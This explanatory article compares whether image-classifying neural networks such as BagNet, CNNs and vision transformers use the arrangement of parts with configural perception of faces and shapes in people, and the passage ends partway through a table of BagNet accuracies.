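# Do neural networks learn how parts are arranged, or only the parts? The evidence compared with human configural perception

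## What is the difference between recognising parts and recognising their arrangement?

People recognise an object partly by its parts and partly by how those parts are arranged. Psychologists call sensitivity to the arrangement configural perception. The vision scientist James Elder and the psychologist Nicholas Baker made pictures by cutting a black silhouette, such as a wolf's, across the middle, flipping the lower half and rejoining the two halves. The wolf's hind legs then stand under its chest, and people find the result confusing even though the ears, paws and tail are all still there. In a York University news article, Elder described the pictures as having "all the right local features, but in the wrong places".

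An artificial neural network learns to label images by adjusting many numerical weights based on examples. A network that labels wolves correctly might depend on the arrangement of their parts, as people do, or it might respond to ears, paws and tails wherever they appear. Tests on ordinary photographs cannot show which, because the wolves in them have their parts in the usual places. Only unusual inputs can distinguish the two possibilities. This is also why the question matters for goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from its training.

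### Parts, arrangements and wholes

A part is a piece of the input small enough for a system to register without regard to the rest, such as an image patch, an eye or a word. The arrangement, or configuration, is where the parts are relative to one another. A relation, such as "above", "inside" or "the same shape as", holds between parts and doesn't belong to any one of them. A whole can have properties that its parts lack. *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational"* (Piepers and Robbins, 2012) gives the example of a square, which has an area although none of its four lines has one.

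Configural processing is any processing in which the arrangement of parts changes what a system perceives or recognises. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) use a similarly broad definition in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Research on faces often uses the term more narrowly. *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception*, for instance, ties it to changes in the distances between intact features. Face researchers also distinguish the basic layout (eyes above nose, nose above mouth) from the exact spacing. Piepers and Robbins report that the layout probably helps people detect a face, and the spacing helps them tell faces apart.

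Holistic processing is a stronger notion than configural processing. It means perceiving the parts as one whole, so that it is hard to judge one part without being influenced by the others. A surveyor who checks whether the windows of a house line up uses their arrangement but can still judge each window alone, so the processing is configural but not holistic.

An object's outline is also different from the arrangement of its parts. Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, distinguishes local shape (the curve or angle at one place), global shape (the outer contour) and configural shape (how the parts are placed relative to each other). *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* similarly distinguishes an object's silhouette from the placement of features inside it, such as the windows of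 a house. A silhouette has no internal features, so the "parts" of the flipped wolf are sections of its outline.

### A classifier that ignores arrangement

It is easy to write down a system with no access to arrangement. Computer scientists call it a bag of features, after the "bag of words" method for documents, which counts how often each word occurs and throws away the order. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built an image classifier of this kind and named it BagNet. It turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers describing the patch's content, its feature vector. It then averages over the patches and applies a set of weights for each category. If the n patches have feature vectors f₁ to fₙ, and w is the weight vector for "wolf", the score for "wolf" is

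score = w · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

Reordering the patches only changes the order of the terms in the sum, which leaves the total unchanged. So it cannot change any category's score or the decision.

Suppose we cut a picture of a cat's face into a 2-by-2 grid of four distinct patches, and the weights for "cat" give the upper left patch a score of 3, the upper right 2.5, the lower left 1.5 and the lower right 1. The picture's score is the average, (3 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1) / 4 = 2. We can put the patches back into the grid in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. All 24 arrangements score 2, including those with the whiskers above the ears, because each patch keeps its score wherever we put it.

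Better features or longer training cannot remove this limit, since it comes from the formula. A more powerful final stage cannot remove it either. *Deep Sets* (2017) describes networks that add up the features of all the items and pass the total through any further network, and the output still cannot depend on order. The further network can, however, make the effect of one part depend on which others are present. In the linear formula, each patch contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the picture, so Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. A non-linear final stage could require wheels, a frame and a saddle together. It would then no longer classify the five wheels as a bike, but it would still classify a heap of bicycle parts as one, so evidence that parts interact does not show that their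 arrangement matters.

A classifier that ignores how patches are arranged can still use the arrangement inside each patch. In the cat example, each upper patch holds an ear above an eye, and shuffling the four patches doesn't change that. What counts as a part therefore depends on the receptive field, the region of the input that can affect a given unit in the network. Brendel and Bethge built BagNets with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, for images 224 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch may hold a whole beak, while a 9-pixel patch holds a piece of its edge. A BagNet ignores arrangement only at scales larger than its patches.

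When parts overlap, an unordered collection of them can still carry information about their arrangement. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a bag of single words cannot distinguish them. A bag of overlapping word pairs can, because one sentence yields "dog bites" and "bites man" and the other yields "man bites" and "bites dog". The shared word fixes the order of the whole sentence, though no pair spans it. Overlapping image patches can carry the same sort of information, which complicates experiments. Under the formula, reordering the patches that the network has already extracted does not change the score. Cutting up and rearranging the picture itself can change it, because patches that straddle the new seams have new contents. Brendel and Bethge note that overlapping receptive fields make it hard to scramble an image without changing the feature counts.

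### Three things a network might have learned

Imagine a network that has learned from photographs to answer "face". It has met buttons and zips in other pictures, but never two buttons above a zip. Three possible concepts would all serve it equally well in training:

| Test picture | Parts-only concept | Fixed-arrangement concept | Relational concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary face | yes | yes | yes |
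| The same features with the mouth above the eyes | yes | no | no |
| Two buttons above a zip, placed like eyes and a mouth | no | no | yes |

A parts-only concept depends only on which parts are present. A fixed-arrangement concept depends on particular parts in particular positions, like a template. A relational concept depends on a relation between parts, and applies even to parts never seen in that relation before. A relational concept is not always better, since a passport gate should reject buttons arranged like a face.

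The picture with the mouth on top exposes a parts-only concept, but a template and a relational concept give the same answer to it. So a network can be sensitive to arrangement without having learned a relation, and a small change to the bag-of-features formula shows how. Let fᵢ now be the patch at position i, and give every position its own weights:

score = (w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + … + wₙ · fₙ) / n

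A classifier could instead give each of the cat's four patches one point in its original place and none elsewhere, then add the points without dividing by four. Of the 24 possible orders, one scores 4, six score 2, eight score 1 and nine score 0. (None scores 3, because if three patches are in place, the fourth must be too.) This classifier is very sensitive to rearrangement, but it never compares one patch with another, and it would give no points to a cat made of unfamiliar materials.

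A large network could store a great many templates for different positions, sizes and viewpoints, and would then appear to recognise relations in more pictures. Piepers and Robbins object to a purely template-based account of face perception because each person's face would need a multitude of templates to cover changes of viewpoint, expression and hairstyle. This objection is weaker for a network with many millions of weights, so the better test is to change the parts. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* illustrates the idea behind such a test with a square made of small green dots. The figure would still be a square if other marks replaced the dots or if it moved elsewhere, because only the spatial relations among the marks matter. The paper suggests that learning of this sort may need dedicated machinery that represents a relation separately from the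 things it relates, but this is one of the main points in dispute.

A network that classifies the button face as a face may have an eye template loose enough to match buttons, since both eyes and buttons are round and often dark. A convincing test of arrangement therefore needs new parts that the network has been shown to tell apart from the old ones.

### The networks in question

Much of the evidence concerns networks trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. Training rewards the correct label regardless of how the network arrives at it.

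Convolutional networks were the standard design for this task through the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values in one neighbourhood. Pooling steps then keep, say, the largest value in each region and discard its exact position within the region. Because each layer works on the previous layer's output, receptive fields grow with depth: one layer of 3-by-3 filters covers 3 pixels across, two layers cover 5, and three cover 7. Brendel and Bethge made BagNet from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, by replacing most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which do not widen the field. In an ordinary deep network, the last units can receive information from most or all of the image. The design therefore permits sensitivity to arrangement, but does not establish whether training produces it.

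*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers, which are now widely used in computer vision. A typical one cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then apply attention, which compares each patch's vector with every other patch's and mixes in information from the others in proportion to how strongly they match. This calculation doesn't depend on where a patch came from, so the network adds a position code to each patch, a learned vector for its place in the image. These codes contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from examples.

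The patch size is a choice. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports on transformers that use single pixels as their units. Compared with 16x16 patches, this gives 256 times as many units and about 65,000 times as many pairs for attention to compare, so larger patches remain usual.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a version without position codes, which they describe as treating the image as a bag of patches. With a simple classifier fitted to five labelled examples per category, it reached 61.4% on ImageNet, against 64.2% with ordinary position codes. They call this a large gap, but most of the accuracy remains. Attention still lets patches interact in the version without codes, and matching edges could in principle reveal which patches were neighbours, so it is not a strict bag of features in the sense of the linear formula. The comparison also uses ordinary photographs,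 so it does not show how the network with codes would respond to rearranged ones.

Contrastive image-text models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn from captions instead of category labels. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for captions. Training moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. How much the model must learn about arrangement depends on those other captions. It can match an image to "a dog chasing a cat" using the nouns alone, unless the batch also contains "a cat chasing a dog".

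### Information present and information used

A network may contain information about arrangement without using it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activity of a frozen network's units at some layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing networks, warns that a successful probe does not show that the network depends on the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. If a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

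*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. AlexNet's answers matched the texture 32.1% of the time and the shape only 19.3%. But a probe on its convolutional layers could identify the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. The probe was trained on such images and AlexNet was not, so the gap somewhat overstates how much shape information AlexNet failed to use. Still, shape became harder to decode in the network's final layers, which suggests that AlexNet lost some of this information before producing its answer.

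Position codes raise the same issue. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a transformer trained on labels with DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. Using 5,000 ImageNet images, it splits each patch's activity into a component due to position, averaged over images, and a remainder due to content. Probes could read off a patch's location almost perfectly in the early layers of both networks, and less accurately in later layers. By the fifth layer, the position components in the label-trained network had collapsed from a two-dimensional grid almost to a line, while DINOv2 preserved the grid throughout. Position also shaped the label-trained network's representations far less than it shaped DINOv2's. That is closer than a probe result to evidence about whether a network uses position, but it still doesn't show what the network's answers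 depend on.

To test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, an experimenter has to keep the parts, change their arrangement, and see whether the network's answer changes. If it does, the network has responded either to the arrangement or to a side effect of the change, such as the new seams between parts. If the answer stays the same across many such changes, the decision did not depend on the arrangements tested. The network may still contain information about the arrangement, which a probe could detect and further training on another task could bring into use.

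## How do psychologists show that people perceive arrangements?

Psychologists test whether people use arrangement by rearranging the parts of a picture, without changing the parts themselves, and measuring the effect on people's speed or accuracy. They have mostly used faces, because people are very good at telling faces apart even though almost all faces have the same parts in the same basic layout.

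In 2002 Daphne Maurer, Richard Le Grand and Catherine Mondloch divided the configural processing of faces into three kinds: detecting a face from its basic layout (first-order relations), holistic processing, and sensitivity to the exact spacing of the features (second-order relations). Burton, Schweinberger and colleagues adopt this division in *Arguments against a 'configural processing' account of familiar face recognition* (2015), but point out that some authors use "holistic" and "configural" interchangeably. A result that an author calls configural may therefore concern only one of the three kinds.

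### Upside-down faces

Turning a photograph of a face upside down preserves its brightness, its contrast and every distance between its features, so any drop in people's performance would not be due to lost information in the picture.

In *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, Yin (1969) showed 26 people series of 40 pictures, each picture for three seconds. Each series mixed two of four kinds of picture: faces, houses, aeroplanes and stick figures in motion. People then saw 12 pairs of each kind and chose the picture they had seen before from each pair. They did the task with both upright and inverted pictures. Guessing would produce six errors in 12 pairs on average.

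| Pictures | Mean errors, upright | Mean errors, inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| Stick figures | 2.35 | 3.27 |

Inversion turned faces from the easiest material into the hardest. People normally see houses upright too, so unfamiliar orientation cannot fully explain this. To check whether inversion does the most damage to whatever is easiest upright, Yin tested 23 more people with line drawings of faces and of faceless figures in period costume. The costumes were easier than the faces when upright, but inversion raised errors on them only from 0.48 to 0.78 out of nine, compared with 1.35 to 2.69 for the faces. This is reasonable evidence against that explanation, although people made so few errors on the costumes that the task may have been too easy to show a moderate loss.

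Yin also asked people how they remembered the pictures. For most materials they looked for a distinguishing feature, but for faces they mostly tried to remember a general impression. None reported being able to do this with an inverted face.

Evidence from single features suggests that unfamiliar parts do not explain these results in people. Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, describe earlier experiments in which inverting a whole face made people slower and less accurate, while inverting one part on its own did not impair recognition of that part. The single-part test is needed because a bag-of-features classifier trained on upright photographs would also do badly on inverted faces. An upside-down eye is a different image patch from an upright one, so the patches would be unfamiliar to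 the classifier.

Faces may not be the only things that produce a large inversion effect. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, attribute the effect to expertise in using spatial relations to tell similar things apart. In their experiments, photographs of dogs produced a large inversion effect when the viewers were experts on the breed, but landscapes did not, even though spatial relations can be important in them too.

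Utz and Carbon (2026), in *Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion*, warn that inversion probably disrupts first-order relations, second-order relations and holistic processing all at once. So a large inversion effect does not show which of them people were using.

### The Thatcher illusion

Thompson (1980), in *Margaret Thatcher*, cut out only the eyes and mouth of a face and put them back upside down. The result looks grotesque when the face is upright, but when the whole picture is upside down, people often fail to notice anything wrong.

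Utz and Carbon measured how the illusion develops as a face turns. They showed people altered and unaltered faces at seven orientations, from upright to upside down in steps of 30 degrees, and asked them to decide quickly whether each face was grotesque. The final analysis covered 27 students in Germany. Turning the picture reduced accuracy more for altered white faces than for unaltered ones. Accuracy for the altered faces fell from 97.8% upright to 82.8% at 90 degrees and 72.9% upside down, while accuracy for the unaltered faces fell from 92.8% upright to 85.2% upside down.

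The students had little experience of Black faces, and they judged altered ones correctly 74.9% of the time when upright and 49.9% when upside down. Utz and Carbon consider this consistent with people relying less on configural processing for less familiar groups of faces. But part of the difference could come from a reluctance to call these faces grotesque, since the students correctly judged 98.6% of the unaltered ones when upright.

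Reaction times for altered white faces are compatible with either a switch from configural to feature-by-feature processing at a certain angle, which some researchers believe happens, or a gradual loss of configural processing. An S-shaped curve fit the reaction times closely, with its steepest rise at about 117 degrees, but a straight line did better in a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters.

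The illusion does not by itself rule out a parts-only concept either. In the upright picture, the eyes and mouth are upside down, so they would look odd even to someone who inspected each feature separately. In the inverted picture, they are the right way up and look normal. People who relied mainly on individual features could therefore experience something like the illusion. Thompson, who discovered it, said of the usual configural explanation almost thirty years later that "my heart isn't really in the explanation" (quoted by Burton and colleagues).

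### Composite faces

A more convincing method leaves one part of the face unchanged and alters its surroundings. In *Configurational Information in Face Perception* (2013, first published in 1987), Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another. The halves fused into what looked like a new, unfamiliar person. People took longer to name the person in one half when the halves were aligned than when one was shifted sideways. The difference disappeared when the composites were upside down.

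Familiar faces might cause this interference because people remember how the rest of each face should look. Young and colleagues tested this possibility with halves of unfamiliar faces that people had seen only as fragments, and still found the effect. Hole (1994), in *Configurational factors in the perception of unfamiliar faces*, replaced naming with matching. In the matching task, people see two composites and judge whether one pair of halves, such as the top halves, is identical while ignoring the other pair. This version needs no learned names, and most later experiments use some form of it.

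Murphy, Gray and Cook (2017), in *The Composite Face Illusion*, explain what the two standard controls rule out. Shifting the halves apart greatly reduces the interference even though the irrelevant half is still close by, so proximity alone is not the cause. But the shift also breaks the continuous outline of the face, which might have made the halves hard to separate. Inversion rules out that explanation, because an inverted composite keeps its outline and people still find the halves much easier to judge separately.

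The irrelevant half of a face slows people down and also changes how the other half looks. Murphy and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged the top half to be closer in age to the bottom half than it really was. Top halves also looked more trustworthy when the bottom halves were trustworthy.

Perhaps the most telling result comes from 12 people, aged 9 to 23, who were born with cataracts in both eyes and had no normal visual experience for their first three to six months. They showed little or no composite effect and judged aligned halves better than people with ordinary vision did. A general visual weakness would have made them worse at this. Their advantage suggests that people with ordinary vision combine the halves even when doing so harms their performance.

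Piepers and Robbins report that the composite effect occurs with human bodies as well as faces, but not with car fronts, novel objects or dogs. Expertise with the novel objects or dogs made no difference, which is a problem for Diamond and Carey's account if inversion and composite effects reflect the same process. Quinn et al. (2025), in *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, extend the effect from top and bottom halves of faces to left and right halves.

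### How to score the composite task

Researchers disagree about how to calculate the composite effect from these judgements. In the original or "partial" design, the irrelevant halves always differ. The experimenter usually analyses only trials in which the relevant halves are identical, and subtracts accuracy with aligned halves from accuracy with misaligned ones. When Leong and colleagues tested 202 young adults in Britain and Malaysia this way, accuracy was 81.0% with misaligned halves and 74.2% with aligned ones, a composite effect of 6.8 percentage points.

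The "complete" design adds trials with identical irrelevant halves. A trial is congruent if both halves point to the same answer (both the same or both different) and incongruent if they point to different answers. The experimenter then calculates sensitivity, written d′, for each condition. *Influence of Perceptual Discriminability and Spatial Distance on Holistic Processing of Faces* gives the standard formula:

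d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit here is a "same" answer when the relevant halves are the same, and a false alarm is a "same" answer when they differ. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

Suppose one person produces these invented results:

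| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, congruent | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Aligned, incongruent | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Misaligned, congruent | 85% | 15% | 2.07 |
| Misaligned, incongruent | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

The congruency effect is 2.56 − 1.05 = 1.51 with aligned halves and 2.07 − 1.68 = 0.39 with misaligned halves. The composite effect is the difference between them, 1.51 − 0.39 = 1.12. Psychologists subtract the misaligned effect because an irrelevant half might sway the answer a little even if the person does not see the two halves as one face. The misaligned condition estimates the size of this influence.

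Supporters of the complete design argue that the partial one confuses perception with response bias, a general readiness to give one answer. For example, a person might have 84% hits and 16% false alarms when the halves are misaligned, and 69% hits and 7% false alarms when they are aligned. Their d′ is about 2.0 in both conditions, so they can tell the top halves apart equally well, but they are more inclined to answer "different" when the halves are aligned. The partial design uses only the trials with identical top halves, so it would show a composite effect of 15 percentage points. Murphy and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about the task distorted scores from the partial design but not from the complete design.

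Critics of the complete design reply that its extra trials can measure something other than seeing the halves as one, because identical bottom halves may prompt a "same" answer even when the person perceives the two halves separately. In support of this, researchers using the complete design have found composite effects with unfamiliar Chinese characters. *Influence of Perceptual Discriminability and Spatial Distance on Holistic Processing of Faces* notes that line patterns can also produce the effect and recommends inverted faces as a control. *Looking at the upper facial half enlarges the range of holistic face processing* cites evidence that the complete design yields similar effects for upright and inverted faces, which would mean that it does not isolate whatever is special about upright faces.

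Both criticisms are reasonable. Scores from the two designs do not correlate across people, so the choice of design matters a great deal when comparing individuals. It matters less for the basic finding, because both designs show that the placement of an irrelevant half affects judgements of the relevant half. Researchers mainly disagree about whether this influence arises in perception or in attention and decision-making.

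### Recognising a nose in its face

James Tanaka and Martha Farah introduced the part-whole task in 1993 to test whether seeing a whole face helps people recognise one of its features. People learn a face and then choose which of two noses, for example, belongs to it. Sometimes they see only the noses, and sometimes they see two whole faces that differ only in the nose, so the rest of the face cannot reveal the answer.

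People nevertheless do better with whole faces than with isolated features. In Leong and colleagues' version, people studied a face for one second before choosing, and were correct on 77.7% of trials with whole faces and 67.6% with isolated features. Tanaka and Farah found no such advantage for parts of houses. *A featural account for own-face processing* notes that some other objects produce a smaller and less consistent advantage than faces do.

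In the simple version of the task, the advantage for whole faces may not depend on how the parts are arranged. A whole face contains more parts than a nose on its own, and these parts could produce the advantage by interacting wherever they are, as in a bag-of-features model with a non-linear final stage.

Tanaka and Joseph Sengco closed this gap in 1997 by moving the eyes of a learned face further apart or closer together. People became worse at recognising the eyes, and also the nose and mouth, which had not moved. The face still had the same parts, so an account based only on parts cannot explain the loss. The effect did not occur with inverted faces, or with houses whose windows were rearranged.

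Some of the advantage may still arise because the test resembled what people studied. Leong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had learned isolated features instead of whole faces later recognised those features better on their own than inside a face. The same effect could explain why people who had studied whole faces showed an advantage for whole faces, although houses should then have shown one too.

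Tanaka and Farah concluded that the representation people use to recognise faces isn't made up of separate parts. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) describe an extreme form of this view, in which people do not break faces down at all and have particular difficulty accessing individual parts. This extreme form is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 67.6% on isolated features, where guessing would give 50%. People evidently retain some information about single parts, even when the rest of the face influences how they judge them.

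### Lines and letters

Faces are so familiar and important to people that results with them may not generalise. Experimenters can use simple patterns to test whether people perceive arrangements when experience gives them little help.

In 1977 James Pomerantz, Lawrence Sager and Robert Stoever showed people four short diagonal lines, one of which slanted the opposite way from the others, and asked them to find the odd one. They then added the same L-shaped corner to each line, making larger figures, so that people had to find, for example, a triangle among three arrows. People were much faster with the corners, even though the corners gave no clue to which line was odd and extra clutter usually slows a search. Pomerantz and colleagues called this a configural superiority effect. Other combinations of lines and contexts slow people down, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more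 to look at.

The usual explanation is that the combined figures have properties that the separate lines lack, such as enclosing a space. Kimchi (2003) calls properties that depend on the relations between parts "holistic properties", and uses "holistic primacy" for the view that people perceive them first. The experiment rules out any account in which people compare the diagonals first and then add the corners, because the corners are identical and adding them could not help. A detector large enough to take in a whole triangle at once could still explain the result. In a neural network with a wide enough receptive field, the triangle could itself be a part.

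David Navon, also in 1977, used large letters made of small ones, such as an H built out of many small S's. The large and small letters vary independently, so the same S's can form a large H or a large S. People report either the large letter or the small letters, and experimenters compare their responses when the two levels agree and when they conflict. Navon found that a conflicting large letter slowed responses to the small letters, while conflicting small letters hardly affected responses to the large one, a result he named global precedence.

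Leong and colleagues showed such letters for 180 milliseconds. When the levels agreed, people took 480 milliseconds on average to report the large letter and 502 to report the small ones. Conflict between the levels cannot explain this difference, but visibility could. The large letters were more than seven times as tall as the small ones, and changing the size or number of the small letters can weaken or reverse global precedence. It is therefore not a general law that people see wholes before parts.

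With compound letters, unlike in the face tasks, recognition does not depend on particular parts, since people can recognise an H built from S's, stars or any other small shapes. This resembles the test for a relational concept, but it is not quite enough, because blurring the picture removes the small letters and leaves something very like an ordinary H, which a template for that letter would match.

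### Do the tasks measure one ability?

If these tasks all measured one ability, people who showed a large effect on one should tend to show large effects on the others. Rezlescu, Susilo and colleagues (2017) tested this in more than 200 people in *The Inversion, Part-Whole, and Composite Effects Reflect Distinct Perceptual Mechanisms*. The correlations among the three effects ranged from −0.03 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. Scores on a test of face perception correlated at 0.42 with the inversion effect, 0.25 with the part-whole effect and 0.04 with the composite effect. Rezlescu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the single term "holistic processing" for all three.

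Leong and colleagues got much the same pattern with a test of memory for faces, and added Navon's letters to the comparison:

| Effect | Correlation with face memory | Correlation with composite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Part-whole | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Composite | 0.08 | (same measure) |
| Global precedence | 0.17 | −0.08 |

The inversion and part-whole effects correlated with each other at 0.19.

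Measurement noise is not a plausible explanation for the correlation of 0.01 that Leong and colleagues found between the inversion and composite effects across both groups. The tasks are fairly noisy, which can hide a real relationship, but the correlation would still be far higher if they measured exactly the same ability. Two such tests would correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means perfectly consistent scores. In the British group, the reliabilities were 0.563 for the inversion effect and 0.442 for the composite effect, which gives an expected correlation of about 0.50. In the Malaysian group, they were 0.674 and 0.663, which gives 0.67.

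However, *Autistic adults exhibit holistic face processing* reports a significant positive correlation between the inversion and composite effects in both autistic and non-autistic participants, and cites other studies that found moderate correlations.

A weak correlation could also have explanations other than separate mechanisms. Leong and colleagues point out that every trial of their memory, inversion and part-whole tests included the correct match, while some trials of their composite task had no match. Confirming that two faces match and rejecting a mismatch may be different skills, and the correlations could reflect that difference. They also suggest that nearly all adults have as much of the ability behind the composite effect as they need, so having more of it does not improve recognition. *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing* argues that researchers have given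 one name to several things. For instance, the composite task measures a failure to ignore part of a face, and there is no particular reason to expect that to go with a benefit from seeing a nose in context.

The weak correlations don't cast doubt on the average effects, all four of which appeared clearly in Leong and colleagues' sample. An effect can be large on average and still correlate with nothing if everyone shows it to a similar degree. But the weak correlations do mean that success or failure on one task is poor evidence about the others, in networks as much as in people.

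### Do people recognise friends by the spacing of their features?

Burton and colleagues accept that people process faces holistically, but they dispute the narrower claim that people identify familiar faces by second-order relations, the distances between features.

They first object that nobody has specified which distances matter. The distance from nose to mouth changes when a person smiles, and the apparent distances between all the features change with the camera's position. These distances can differ as much between two photographs of one person as between two people. Engineers tried for years to build automatic face recognition on such measurements, but gave up because it did not work.

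People also tolerate large changes in spacing. Graham Hole and colleagues found in 2002 that stretching a photograph to twice its normal height did not make people slower or less accurate at recognising a familiar face. Sandford and Burton (2014), in *Tolerance for distorted faces*, gave people stretched or squashed faces and asked them to restore the proportions by dragging the corner of a window. Average errors ranged from 8% to 13% across the experiments. People were no more accurate with faces they knew, although familiarity did help with company trademarks.

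But changes that preserve spacing can make faces much harder to recognise. Photographic negatives and traced line drawings keep every feature in its place, yet people recognise faces poorly in both. When experimenters wrap one person's skin colouring and shading around a three-dimensional model of another person's head, viewers mostly identify the person whose colouring and shading were used.

People could still use spacing to recognise a stretched face if they relied on proportions along each axis separately. Stretching a picture to twice its height doubles all its vertical distances but leaves their ratios unchanged. If the gap from eyes to nose is 1.5 times the gap from nose to mouth, it remains so after the stretch. This explanation also fits another result that Burton and colleagues mention, that people find faces harder to recognise after a shear, which slants the picture to one side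 and so changes the horizontal positions of the features relative to one another. It fits less well with changes of camera distance, which alter the proportions in more complicated ways and which people who know a face rarely notice.

The evidence about surfaces also needs careful reading, because these studies use "texture" in a special sense. To separate texture from shape, researchers typically warp each photograph until its features line up with those of an average face. The warped picture still has the person's eyebrows, skin tones and shadows in their places on the face, so someone who recognises it is not using an unordered collection of patches. The finding that texture dominates shape in familiar faces is therefore evidence against the importance of exact distances between features, but it is only weak evidence about whether people need the parts in their usual layout.

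Negatives also show that people can see a face as a whole and still have trouble recognising it. Murphy and colleagues report that the composite illusion, in which people fuse the two halves of a face, is about as strong in negatives as in ordinary grey photographs when measured with the partial design.

### Do people represent relations separately from parts?

The face experiments are good evidence that people do not use a parts-only concept, but they do not rule out templates. A detailed template of a familiar face would also match the face poorly if the eyes were moved or the lower half came from someone else.

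Structural-description theory makes a stronger claim, that people represent a relation, such as "above", separately from the parts it connects. In 1987 Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise everyday objects by dividing them into simple volumes called geons, such as cylinders, bricks and cones, and describing how these are connected. He suggested that a few dozen geons would be enough. A mug and a bucket can consist of the same two geons, a cylinder and a curved tube. According to Biederman's theory, people tell them apart by the position of the tube, which is beside the cylinder in the mug and above it in the bucket.

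Structural descriptions and holistic processing both depend on arrangement, but they are almost opposites, because a structural description keeps the parts separate and lists the relations between them. The theory of structural descriptions cannot explain how people tell one face from another, because all ordinary faces have much the same structural description.

John Hummel and Biederman built a neural network on these lines in 1992. They had to solve the binding problem. Suppose a network has units for "cylinder", "curved tube", "above" and "below". A bucket activates all four, but so would a cylinder standing on top of a curved tube. If the network only records which units are active, it can't tell the two objects apart, because the relations are just more features in the bag. Hummel and Biederman solved this by using timing to link each part to its position. For a bucket, the units for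 "curved tube" and "above" fire together, and those for "cylinder" and "below" fire together at a different moment. The same "above" unit can then work with any geon, including one that the network has never seen on top. The network has a relational concept in the full sense because its designers built the relation in.

The evidence that people do the same is less direct. Biederman found that people had great difficulty recognising line drawings after he deleted the places where edges meet, which reveal the volumes. Deleting similar amounts of line elsewhere did much less damage. This supports the idea that people recover volumes, but it doesn't show that they separately represent how the volumes relate. The theory also predicts that changing the viewpoint should matter little as long as the same geons remain visible. In several later experiments, people were slower or less accurate with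 unfamiliar views, which led other researchers to propose that people store several views of each object and compare new images with them. Those stored views would be closer to fixed-arrangement concepts.

In 2022 Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner made synthetic images that contained the same complex visual features as a photograph of an object, but scrambled across space. People could easily pick out the real object from among such images. Jagadeesh and Gardner then built models to do the same task using brain imaging of the parts of human visual cortex that respond most to particular categories of object. These models could not find the real object, and neither could models based on networks trained on ImageNet. Poor recordings do not seem to explain why the brain-based models failed, because those models could predict people's performance at categorising images.

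Jagadeesh and Gardner describe the representations in these regions as texture-like, because they carry information about which features are present but much less about whether those features are in their natural arrangement. The people in the experiment did perceive the arrangement, so their brains must have extracted it somehow. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the same brain activity differently for each image, the resulting representation was more selective for the natural arrangement. It seems that these regions hold some of the information, and that people's ability to see that an object is correctly put together depends on how later stages read it out.

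## How far can a network get with an unordered collection of patches?

A network can label most ImageNet photographs correctly from small patches, with no access to their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge showed this with BagNet, whose accuracy is solid evidence about what ImageNet requires. They also suggested that the ordinary networks of the time worked in a similar way. The evidence for that is more mixed, and later experiments show that at least some transformers depend heavily on where the patches are.

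### From patches to a label

BagNet-33, the version with the largest patches, looks at every 33-pixel window of a photograph, each covering about 2% of the picture. It describes each window with 2,048 numbers and scores the window for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The scores for "wolf", laid out by position, form a map of the regions that count for or against that category. A category's overall score is the average of its map, which is equivalent to the formula given earlier.

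The usual measure, top-1 accuracy, is the share of pictures whose highest-scoring category is correct. Random guessing would give 0.1%. The ResNet-50 figure below comes from *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), and the others come from Doshi and colleagues.

| Network | Region that can affect a final unit | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 41.4% |
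| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 61.3% |
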